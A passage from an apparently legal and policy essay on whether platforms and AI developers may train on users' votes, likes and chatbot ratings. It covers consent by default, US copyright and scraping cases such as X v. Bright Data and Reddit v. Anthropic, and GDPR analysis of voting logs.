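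Enforcement has been limited. In March 2024 Reddit told investors that the FTC was conducting a non-public inquiry into its sale and licensing of users' content for AI training. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with chatbots, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they used personal information from conversations. The next month, 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked the FTC to investigate Meta's plan to use AI chats to target advertisements, complaining that Meta offered no way to opt out. By the end of 2025 the FTC had announced no case against a major AI developer for quietly changing its terms.

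Private lawsuits are another way to challenge consent by default. PolitiFact describes a California case in which the plaintiffs accuse Google of giving Gemini access to people's e-mail and other private messages by default, where users previously had to turn the access on. The plaintiffs rely on the state's 1967 wiretapping law. The case concerns messages rather than reactions.

### What people understand

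In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford compared the privacy policies and related documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The researchers also found that the policies often left out essential information, so even a patient reader couldn't have learned exactly what they were agreeing to.

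Few people read terms closely before agreeing to them. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of American adults said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading a privacy policy, and 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with their employers and claim their first-born child as payment.

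The students had little reason to care about a website they had never heard of, so people may pay more attention to a service where they discuss their health. But there is some evidence that they don't understand those services well either. For *It's a Fair Game, or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that the design of the privacy controls and mistaken ideas about how the systems worked kept people from understanding the risks. The sample was small, but the interviews were about the kind of service at issue here.

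Defaults change people's answers even when the question is short and clear. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked participants in an online survey whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, and 96% agreed when they had to tick a box to avoid it. Both groups could change the default with one click. Agreeing to hear about surveys matters less than sharing a private conversation, so the gap may be smaller for AI training. But if a default can double the rate of agreement, a company can't treat every switch left on as a decision to share. AI developers could measure the effect of their own defaults by asking a random sample of users to choose with no option preselected.

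### The Stack Overflow protest

When Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, several contributors tried to delete their most popular answers or replace them with protests. One user reported that moderators reversed his edits within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Stack Overflow held that answers become part of a shared resource that other people rely on, and it already prevented authors from deleting an answer that the questioner had accepted.

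The company had a fair point about readers. Someone searching for the cause of an error message gains nothing from finding a protest where the answer used to be, and the contributors had agreed to licences they couldn't withdraw. But the protesters had written their answers, many of them years before ChatGPT existed, to help other programmers, and they had no other obvious way to object. They were few compared with the site's membership, so the protest shows that some contributors felt strongly but is little evidence of what most of them thought.

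The protesters were trying to withdraw votes as well as answers. Deleting an answer with 500 upvotes would also have removed its score, and with it the voters' judgement, from the public page. Those voters had no say in the deletion or the sale. The protesters' edits briefly allowed voters to change their votes, but there is no sign that many noticed.

### Does continued use mean agreement?

Companies can make a reasonable case that terms of service produce consent. Nobody has to use a chatbot or vote on a forum. The terms are public, the company gives notice when they change, and people who object to training can often switch it off or leave. Users also get something in return, often a free service that their reactions help to improve. Negotiating separately with hundreds of millions of people would be impractical, and many would be annoyed to be asked for permission every time they clicked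 a heart.

Consent through terms of service works best for a new rating in an AI product. The user knows that a machine wrote the answer and could guess that the company would use a thumbs-down to improve it. Training on the rest of the conversation is more surprising, especially for someone who has already refused. Very few people who upvoted a recipe in 2012 could have foreseen that their vote might help teach a machine to write. Reddit's licence covers media "now known or later developed", which protects Reddit when technology changes, even if its users could not have predicted the change.

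Users can't negotiate the terms of service. They can only accept them or go without the service, and a company loses almost nothing when one user leaves. Business customers get better terms, partly because they pay more and have trade secrets to protect, but their contracts show that AI companies can run a service without training on customer data by default. An individual who wants the same treatment has to find the setting and also avoid using the thumbs buttons.

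Being able to leave a service gives users little protection when its competitors have similar terms. King and colleagues found that all six companies they studied train on users' chats by default. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini will have to opt out again, and may lose features by doing so. Forums are even harder to replace because their value comes from the people already there. A programmer can copy their own answers to a new site but can't bring the readers, discussions or votes.

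Voters have one option that authors lack, which is to keep reading without voting. They lose little by doing so, at least on pages that remain open to people without accounts, but it keeps only their future votes out of the data. It also means that the people who still vote, whose tastes may be quite different, decide which answers rise to the top of the page and which answers a model trained on the scores will learn to prefer.

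## Who can own a vote: copyright, contract and scraping cases

Reddit's terms allow it to use its users' votes, but that permission doesn't make Reddit their owner or let it forbid others to copy them. In the United States, probably nobody owns a vote. Platforms that want to keep outsiders away from posts and votes have therefore sued over broken contracts, overloaded servers and evaded barriers. Nearly all the arguments in these cases concern posts, and judges have mentioned reactions only in passing.

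### Votes, scores and rankings in US copyright law

US copyright protects original expression, meaning something a person made with at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court explained this requirement in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published an alphabetical directory of its customers. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, copied more than a thousand listings without permission. The Court ruled that Feist could do so because names and telephone numbers are facts, alphabetical order takes no creativity, and the effort of compiling a directory (the "sweat of the brow") does not earn copyright.

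A vote looks much like one of Rural's listings, because it records the fact that an account approved of a post at a certain time. Even if an upvote also expresses an opinion, choosing between two arrows leaves almost no room for originality, however much thought went into the choice. Courts have protected some numbers that express opinions. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), for example, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a price guide's estimates of coin values were original because its editors had used judgement to reach them.

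In the 2024 *Order Dismissing Complaint* in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Feist* and gave "likes, user names, short comments" as examples of content that Congress had left without copyright protection. This was one step in a longer argument about scraping, so it doesn't settle whether copyright protects reactions, but it is what one would expect from *Feist*.

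A score is even less likely to qualify, since a computer produces it by adding and subtracting votes. Selections and rankings are harder cases, because copyright can protect a collection of facts if someone made original choices about what to include or how to arrange it. The choice of forums, minimum score and timing rule behind SHP, the Stanford dataset of Reddit preferences, may well be original enough. The protection would be thin, because another researcher could take the same scores and select from them differently.

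A list of comments in order of score is as mechanical as an alphabetical directory. Reddit can also sort comments by more elaborate formulas. Copyright can protect the code that runs such a formula but not the method itself, and it is doubtful whether it protects each list the code produces. In a later ruling, Alsup left open whether X had a copyright in how it organised its users' content, because X hadn't alleged that anyone copied that organisation.

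### The European database right

The European Union gives databases a second kind of protection, which requires no creativity. Under a 1996 directive, a company that has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. It can also stop them from repeatedly taking small parts that add up to a substantial one. Britain has kept its own version since leaving the EU. Rural's directory might have qualified for this protection, and Reddit's billions of scores might too.

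In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that only money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts as investment, not money spent on creating data. The bookmaker in that case had used lists of runners that the Board itself drew up. A forum could argue that its users create the votes, while it pays to collect them and remove the fraudulent ones. A scraper could reply that a vote doesn't exist until the forum records the click. I think the forum has the better argument, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on votes.

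The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, and Reddit is a Delaware company with its headquarters in San Francisco. A European subsidiary could claim the right only if it had made the investment itself. The Court of Justice held in *CV-Online Latvia* (2021) that the maker must also show that the copying threatens its chance of recovering its investment, though a platform that sells data licences could probably show this. A 2019 directive also lets research organisations analyse databases they can lawfully access, and lets anyone else do so unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form.

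A European platform without a database right could still rely on its contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the 1996 Database Directive doesn't limit what a website's terms may forbid when neither copyright nor the database right protects its data. American judges disagree about whether terms of service can restrict the use of data that copyright doesn't protect.

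### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Users of X and Reddit grant the platform a non-exclusive licence to their posts, so it may use the posts but can't sue a scraper for copying them. The platform could try to make users hand over their copyright, but Alsup pointed out that this would jeopardise the legal protections platforms have when they publish other people's material.

X instead sued Bright Data under state law. Bright Data sells datasets it has scraped, scraping tools, and proxy services that let customers send requests through other internet addresses. X's terms forbade scraping and selling its content without permission. In May 2024 Alsup divided X's claims into those about access to its servers and those about the copying and sale of data, and dismissed them all.

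The access claims failed because X had described no real harm to its servers. The copying claims failed because federal law can displace, or preempt, state law that conflicts with it, and Alsup held that enforcing X's terms would undermine the Copyright Act. Enforcement would let X exclude people from posts that belonged to its users, require permission for uses that copyright law may allow for free as fair use, and control material that Congress had left open to all, such as likes. Alsup might have viewed a contract negotiated between two companies differently, but X was imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people.

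Defendants normally rely on the section of the Copyright Act that expressly preempts state claims equivalent to copyright. Alsup instead asked the broader question of whether X's terms obstructed the purpose of the Act. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, says that very few courts have applied this approach to terms of service, and that it avoids a line of Ninth Circuit decisions that let contract claims survive the ordinary test. The post welcomes the approach, but another judge is free to reject it.

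X tried again, alleging in more detail that scrapers made up only 3–5% of its total traffic but as much as 99% of requests to some parts of the site, and that this forced it to buy 10–20% more server capacity at a cost of over $100 million a year. Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, let the access claims go ahead that November, including the claim that Bright Data had broken X's rules on access, but still refused to allow the copying claims. He compared X to a historian whose rival takes only the quotations and raw facts from the historian's manuscript. The historian might be able to sue the rival for getting at the manuscript unlawfully, but not for copying quotations and facts that the historian never owned.

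The two companies put the case on hold in June 2025 after reaching a settlement in principle, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*. A final settlement would leave the Ninth Circuit with no appeal to decide, so other courts could find Alsup's trial-court rulings persuasive but wouldn't have to follow them.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025. Reddit alleges that Anthropic tried to access its data more than 100,000 times after July 2024 (Claims Journal, 2025). If each of 100,000 visits had returned 100 comments, the total would be 10 million, less than 0.1% of Reddit's archive. The visits may have broken Reddit's rules, but we can infer little from their number about how much of Reddit was used to train Claude, because developers could also get old threads from public copies such as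 Pushshift's.

Reddit also alleges that Anthropic exploited posts that users had deleted, as the National Law Review's *Beyond Copyright* (2025) explains. Reddit notifies its licensees of deletions through its Compliance API. Anthropic has no licence and doesn't use this system, so Reddit argues that users can't know whether their deleted posts are still in Claude's training data. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, and the argument doesn't show that any particular deleted post is there. Reddit wants damages and, The Decoder reports, the deletion of all models and datasets that contain its content.

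Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself vigorously. In July 2025 it moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying and that the Copyright Act preempted its claims. It called Reddit's descriptions of those claims "mere labels". Anthropic has reason to prefer copyright law, because Reddit doesn't own most of the posts and fair use is a defence to a copyright claim but not to a contract claim. Vivek Jayaram, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thought Reddit was avoiding a pure copyright fight because it would be harder to win.

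Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. She applied the ordinary two-part preemption test. Anthropic satisfied the first part because Reddit's content was the kind of work that copyright covers. It failed the second part, which required Reddit's claims to be equivalent to copyright claims, because Thompson found that each claim contained something extra. The table draws on two law firms' accounts of her order, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

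| Claim | What Reddit alleges | The extra element |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic scraped Reddit for commercial use, against the user agreement | The agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's infrastructure |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited from Reddit's platform without authorisation | Anthropic allegedly bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance |
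| Trespass to chattels (interference with another's property) | Anthropic's bots used and impaired Reddit's servers | The same as for unjust enrichment |
| Tortious interference with contract | Anthropic disrupted Reddit's agreement with its users | The agreement includes duties to protect users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic gained an unfair advantage and misled the public | Anthropic allegedly claimed to obey robots.txt while ignoring it |

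Thompson wrote that Anthropic was bound by the user agreement and had knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with its users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that these statements rest on Reddit's untested allegations rather than findings of fact. Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and the law required her to send it back if there was any doubt. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain", though he agreed that Reddit's terms allow bots but prohibit scraping.

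Thompson and Alsup sit in the same district court, and their rulings conflict less than they seem to. Thompson asked whether Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims, while Alsup asked whether X's terms obstructed copyright law. Several of the extra elements Thompson found in Reddit's claims, such as impaired servers and bypassed safeguards, concern access, and Alsup also let X's access claims proceed once X had described real harm. He wrote that copyright law shouldn't preempt a platform's claims to protect its users' privacy, although he doubted that X was pursuing any. The rulings do conflict on whether a platform can use its standard terms to forbid copying public data when this doesn't harm its servers.

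As of late September 2026, Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer the allegations on their merits. It can raise preemption again in the state court, this time as a defence. Reddit acknowledged in its *Motion to Remand* (2025) that preemption can be a defence even where it doesn't give a federal court jurisdiction, so Alsup's argument could still matter.

The same motion cites the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained preference models partly on Reddit votes. Reddit also told the court that up- and down-voting determines quality on its site. So Reddit knows that votes have been useful to Anthropic, but it has made no separate claim for them.

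### Two suits over Google's search pages

Reddit's second case is against companies that allegedly took its content from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. SerpApi sells a tool that scrapes those results. Reddit accuses Perplexity, whose AI answers questions using text it looks up, of using the tool to collect extracts from Reddit. Reddit's original *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York that October, also named two other data-scraping firms, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

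The main claim relies on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works, or selling tools for doing so. Google's SearchGuard system uses CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software) and other tests to block bots. SerpApi allegedly gets past it by imitating human visitors and using proxy servers. This kind of claim suits a platform that doesn't own its content, because the Act lets any injured person sue.

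On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA case go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasons. Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, and it could plausibly have lost a licence fee from Perplexity. Extracts of several sentences could be creative enough for copyright. SearchGuard could count as an access control even though people can read the same results, much as a facial-recognition door controls access even though it opens for residents. Perplexity argued that it couldn't be liable for merely buying scraped data, but Reddit alleged that Perplexity set up and ran the searches itself.

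Engelmayer dismissed three claims. One relied on a different part of section 1201, which covers tools for defeating protection against copying. It failed because SearchGuard controls who can see a page but not what they do with it afterwards. He held that copyright law preempted the other two, which were for unjust enrichment and unfair competition under New York law. He thought that evading a barrier did not make these claims different in kind from a complaint about copying, whereas Thompson had thought that bypassing safeguards did. Another New York judge, Sidney Stein, also found unjust enrichment claims over AI training preempted in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, according to Sookman (2025). Reddit's remaining state claim, for conspiracy, survives alongside its other DMCA claims.

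These claims cover only recent scraping, because Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 and Reddit's lawyer conceded that the company wasn't making DMCA claims about 2024. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* that SerpApi denied the allegations on 28 August and filed antitrust counterclaims.

On 20 July, eleven days before Engelmayer's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all the claims in a similar case that Google had brought against SerpApi in California. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed* quotes her as holding that, where results contain no copyrighted content, SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access". She dismissed the claims about those results permanently. Google had 21 days to rewrite its claims about copyrighted material,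 such as licensed pictures, but would have to show that the owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect it. The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* notes that this might force Google to admit how much unlicensed content its results contain.

Engelmayer distinguished the two cases by their contracts. Google had alleged little beyond holding licences, while Reddit pointed to specific terms requiring Google to guard Reddit's content. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies will be in a stronger position if they document who may use their data and who must protect it. The judges also seem to view extracts differently. Gonzalez Rogers treated web addresses, snippets and index data as public facts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search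 Results Dismissed*, while Engelmayer thought at least some snippets could be protected.

SerpApi asked the California court on 24 August to end the case permanently, which suggests that Google has refiled. An order that allows a party to amend its claims isn't a final judgment, so the parties normally can't appeal it yet.

### Collecting scores without posts

Suppose a researcher wants the scores of a million Reddit comments but none of their text. No court has ruled on such a case, so the table gives my analysis of how the judges' reasoning would apply.

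| Legal ground | Scores on pages open to anyone | Scores behind a login or bot barrier |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Very weak claim, since scores are facts | The same |
| Contract | Disputed: Alsup's reasoning would defeat the claim, Thompson's might allow it | Stronger, especially if the collector accepted the terms to open an account |
| Trespass to servers | Depends on the load, whatever the bot collects | The same |
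| DMCA | No claim without a barrier | Possible if the barrier also protects posts |
| Computer-access laws | Weak in the Ninth Circuit | Stronger if the collector gets past a password |
| European database right | Possible for a maker based in the EU | The same |

The researcher could therefore probably collect scores lawfully from open pages in the United States if the bot worked slowly enough not to strain the site, although contract law is the main source of doubt.

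A platform might argue that because votes are facts that copyright doesn't protect, copyright law doesn't prevent it from enforcing its contract terms on them under state law. X argued this about its lists of followers. Alsup rejected the argument because Congress had deliberately left such facts unprotected, and because federal copyright law can displace state claims even over material it doesn't protect. Under his reasoning, a platform would have no more power over scores than over posts. Thompson didn't need to decide this because she was considering Reddit's content as a whole, but her emphasis on methods of access would also apply to a bot that collected only scores.

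Even if the contract is valid, the platform must show that the breach caused it a loss. Collecting a small sample of scores would use almost none of Reddit's server time, but Reddit could instead claim the fee it would have charged for the data. Alsup accepted a similar theory as plausible when X said that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for X's API. The claim would be reasonable against a company that collected scores on a commercial scale, but weaker against an academic to whom Reddit had promised free access.

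Reddit's pages show scores next to comments, so a bot that loads a page to read a score also makes a temporary copy of the text. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2003), a California court held that such brief copying was fair use when done to extract facts about events. Alsup quoted the court's remark that nobody could complain if a secretary copied the same facts from a screen by hand. A researcher who kept only the scores and the comments' ID numbers would have a good defence, and a better one than a company that kept the whole page.

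The DMCA is riskier because evading the barrier is itself the violation. Someone who tricked SearchGuard to read a score would also gain access to any protected text on the page, even if they kept none of it. Courts disagree about whether the evasion must be connected to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit has held that it need not be, and Engelmayer avoided the question. If a connection is necessary, a collector of bare scores has a strong defence. Collecting from a page that contained only ID numbers and scores would be safer still because, by Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, a barrier in front of it would protect no copyrighted work. Stein held in *Ziff Davis* that simply ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention.

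Computer-access laws, written mainly against hacking, add little protection for open pages. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought the main federal statute probably didn't apply to scraping public pages, and warned that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies". In August 2026 it also lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a customer tells the agent to act on Amazon's site, the court treats the customer, not Perplexity, as accessing Amazon's computers. By the same logic, Reddit users who asked an agent to record the scores on threads they can see might be the ones accessing Reddit, though they would still be bound by Reddit's terms.

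Reddit's move towards requiring logins would strengthen its legal position as well as its technical one. A scraper with an account has clicked to accept the user agreement, so it can't claim it never saw the terms, and a password is a clearer barrier than a request in robots.txt. The scores would be no more original than before, but scrapers could break the law in more ways by collecting them.

Scores alone aren't enough to train a reward model, because the training data must include the text of the answers that people preferred. Scores are useful to someone who already has the text, such as a researcher with a copy of SHP who wants to check whether later votes have reversed the preference in any of its pairs. Researchers could also share lists of comment ID numbers and scores, and let users obtain the comments separately. Each user would then need permission from the commenters, a licence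 from the platform or a fair-use argument for copying the comments.

The private record of who voted for what is easier for a platform to protect, because outsiders can't see it. American law can treat valuable information as a trade secret if its holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret, even if the information isn't original. Reddit's voting logs, unlike its public scores, could plausibly qualify. Reddit could then sue someone who stole the logs without having to show that anyone owned the votes in them.

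## Privacy law and the use of reactions for training

A person who casts a vote can have rights over the record of it, even if nobody owns the vote. Privacy law protects people from some uses of information about them, regardless of who created the information or whether it is original. It puts few limits on the use of public scores but restricts the use of the private voting log much more.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

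### When a reaction is personal data

A vote stored under an account is personal data. This is true even if the account doesn't show the user's real name, because the platform usually has an e-mail or IP address that can be traced to them. A total of 40 upvotes normally isn't personal data about the voters, because nobody can tell from it who voted. Very small totals can be an exception. If a comment in a private group of three has one upvote, the commenter can probably guess who gave it.

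A post's score can also be personal data about its author. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate. A score of −30 is likewise a judgement of somebody's work, so a company that buys posts with usernames and scores receives personal data about the authors even if it learns nothing about the voters.

If a platform replaces the usernames in its voting records with codes and keeps the key, the records are still personal data in its hands. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The organisation that collected the data must still tell its users who will receive it.

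Replacing names with codes often protects people less than it seems to. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from about 500,000 customers with the names removed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov found that eight of a customer's ratings were enough to identify that customer's record 99% of the time, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Someone could probably match a coded Reddit log to real accounts in a similar way, because people often vote in threads where they also comment under their usernames.

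### What likes reveal

Reactions can reveal things that people never chose to disclose. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied more than 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes (about 170 each on average), profile details and psychological test results. They made a table of who liked what, reduced it to 100 broad dimensions of taste, and used these to predict each person's traits.

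A model using only likes distinguished gay from straight men with 88% accuracy, Black from white Americans with 95%, and Democrats from Republicans with 85%. Obvious clues were rare, as fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups.

The 88% means that, given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model could correctly label 88% of men. A model this good might flag 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. If 5% of men are gay, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men out of every 1,000, so most of the men it flagged would be straight. Such a model can harm people even though it is unreliable about any individual.

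The likes in the study were mostly for pages about things such as bands and brands, and those likes probably reveal more about a person than an upvote on a recipe does. But people can interpret some forum votes without a statistical model. For example, a long series of upvotes in a Reddit forum for people with diabetes is a strong hint about the voter's health.

### When a vote counts as sensitive data

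The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

The Court of Justice reads this ban broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required people in certain public roles to declare their private interests, parts of which appeared online. The Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation and therefore counted as processing sensitive data. The same reasoning would cover a voting record that plainly pointed to the voter's illness or religion. It less clearly covers a statistical guess based on 170 likes, because the Lithuanian case involved a simple deduction from a name.

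In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court considered Meta's practice of combining Facebook accounts with records of users' activity on other sites. It held that data can be sensitive even if the information they reveal is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. This also protects the 190 straight men in the example. If a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the entire set under the ban.

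The Court also said that clicking a "Like" or "Share" button on another site makes the resulting data manifestly public only if the user had already explicitly chosen, for example through their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people. A like that appears publicly under someone's name may meet this condition, but a Reddit vote that only the voter and Reddit can see does not.

Read literally, these rulings would prevent a general forum from processing its voting log without explicit consent from every voter, because some votes are bound to reveal something sensitive. Regulators have not enforced the law this strictly against forums, and a German court avoided a similar result for AI training.

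### Testing a forum's plans

Suppose a Dublin company runs a general discussion forum and has kept every vote its million members have cast since 2012. It wants to train a reward model on the voting log and sell AI developers a copy with codes in place of usernames.

A company that collected votes to rank posts must get fresh consent to train AI on them or show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Training a reward model to rank answers on the same forum is close to the original purpose, but training a general chatbot is much further from it. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, took this view of Meta's plans in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*, describing AI training on posts shared for social reasons as "a substantial shift" that might not ordinarily be compatible.

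Consent would be the safest legal ground for training on members' reactions, but many members have left, and those who agreed might have different tastes from the rest. The company could instead argue that its contract with members requires the processing. The Court of Justice accepts this only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and a forum can operate without training a reward model. That leaves legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, explained how to apply this ground to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must pass all three parts of the legitimate interest test.

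A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example, so a reward model for a chatbot should qualify. An interest in selling the log might also qualify, since the Court of Justice held in 2024 that commercial interests can be legitimate. That case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors.

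**Necessity** means that the processing must serve the purpose and that there is no less intrusive way to achieve it. This is the company's weakest point, because public totals are already enough to create preference pairs, as the Stanford dataset SHP shows. The company could reply that it needs the log to correct for placement on the page and for groups of accounts that vote together. But it could make those corrections itself, store the adjusted totals and train on them, so that neither the reward model nor the buyer would need individual members' votes. In the tennis case, the Court also noted that the association could have asked its members before passing on their details, and the forum could do the same.

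Under the balancing test, members' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how private the data is, how its use might affect people, and what they could reasonably expect when they supplied it. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't automatically make it something users expect. A member who upvoted a post in 2012 expected the post to move up the page, and may have voted more freely because nobody could see the vote. On the other hand, the company got the votes directly from its members and can easily contact those who are still active.

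The company can improve its position with safeguards beyond those the law requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, letting people opt out without giving a reason, waiting between collecting the data and training on them, and deleting data on request even when the law does not require it. The company could also leave out forums about health, religion and politics, though some sensitive votes would remain in other forums.

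Training on adjusted totals would probably pass the test. If the company adopts strong safeguards, it could argue that training on the log passes too. Selling the coded log without consent would probably fail, because buyers could get most of what they need from totals.

Before using members' reactions for training, the company must tell them what it plans to do, its legal ground for doing so, and who will receive the data. Members can object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Any buyer that receives personal data needs its own legal ground and must give its own notice, which is hard when it can identify people only by code.

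### When the training was unlawful

If the company trains on the log without a valid legal ground, regulators can fine it, suspend the processing or order it to delete the data. The EDPB says regulators can also order it to delete the model if this is proportionate. They can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, and whether retraining the model would fix it.

If a model trained unlawfully on personal data isn't deleted, the legal consequences depend on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, regulators count the unlawful training against the developer when they assess the developer's later use of the model. Another company that deploys the model must make reasonable checks on how the developer trained it. If nobody can realistically extract personal data from the model, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make its later use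 unlawful. The developer must prove that such extraction is unrealistic, not just call the model anonymous.

This exception could favour developers that train on votes. A reward model outputs only a number. It may memorise some of the posts it was trained on, which would be a problem for the people who wrote them, but it is unlikely to reveal who voted for those posts. A developer that trained a model on votes it had no right to use might therefore be allowed to keep using the model, unless a regulator ordered its deletion as a penalty for the original training.

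### Meta, X and LinkedIn

The main European disputes have been about posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for all three companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

| Company | Result | Data discussed | Were reactions included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Irish regulator did not block training; Cologne court refused to stop it | Public posts, photos, comments, ratings and reviews | Likes not named; ratings of Meta AI's answers fell outside the court case |
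| X | Stopped using certain data in 2024; inquiry opened in 2025 | Public posts | Not named |
| LinkedIn | Narrowed its plans; training went ahead without formal approval | Profile details and public posts | Not named |

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its models on public content from European adults. It paused in June after the DPC raised concerns, and the DPC then requested Opinion 28/2024. The *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made before trying again, including a simpler objection form, longer notice, and filters on the training data and the model's output. The DPC required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its measures were working.

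A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an AI suited to regional customs and that no alternative would clearly work as well. It thought users could reasonably expect their material to be used for AI training only if they had posted it since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. But the court also allowed Meta to use older posts, because users could object or make them private.

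The court accepted that the training set would contain sensitive data. It held that users had made their own public posts manifestly public. It decided that the ban applied to sensitive information about other people only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove that information. It borrowed this approach from a ruling on search engines and acknowledged that the Court of Justice might need to consider the point in full proceedings.

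The court described the public data as including comments, ratings and Marketplace reviews, but did not mention likes. The consumer group had limited its claim to material that users had published, so the court did not consider interactions with Meta AI, such as giving its answers a heart or a thumbs-down. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a critical account by a German law professor, quotes Meta's objection form as covering public posts, photos and comments as well as interactions with AI. Europeans who object should therefore be able to keep the hearts they give Meta AI's answers out of training, although the form doesn't mention hearts.

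The Cologne decision is a poor precedent for training on private votes. The court saw limited harm in the training largely because anyone could already read the posts. It also relied on users' ability to make old posts private, which does not protect a vote that was already private. The court suggested that training a general AI goes well beyond the product improvements users might expect, and this applies at least as strongly to an old upvote.

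The court also held that Meta could put Facebook and Instagram data in the same training set, because it wasn't linking any person's two accounts. EU competition rules restrict such linking by very large platforms. A reward model that learned each user's tastes from their reactions on both apps might break those rules.

Pesch criticises the court for giving too much weight to informal statements from a Meta executive and to the DPC's one-page statement, which appeared the night before the hearing. According to two people present, one of them on the consumer group's side, Hamburg's regulator announced at the hearing that it would take urgent action against Meta. It dropped the plan after the judgment. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another attempt to stop the training, finding that the matter was not urgent enough.

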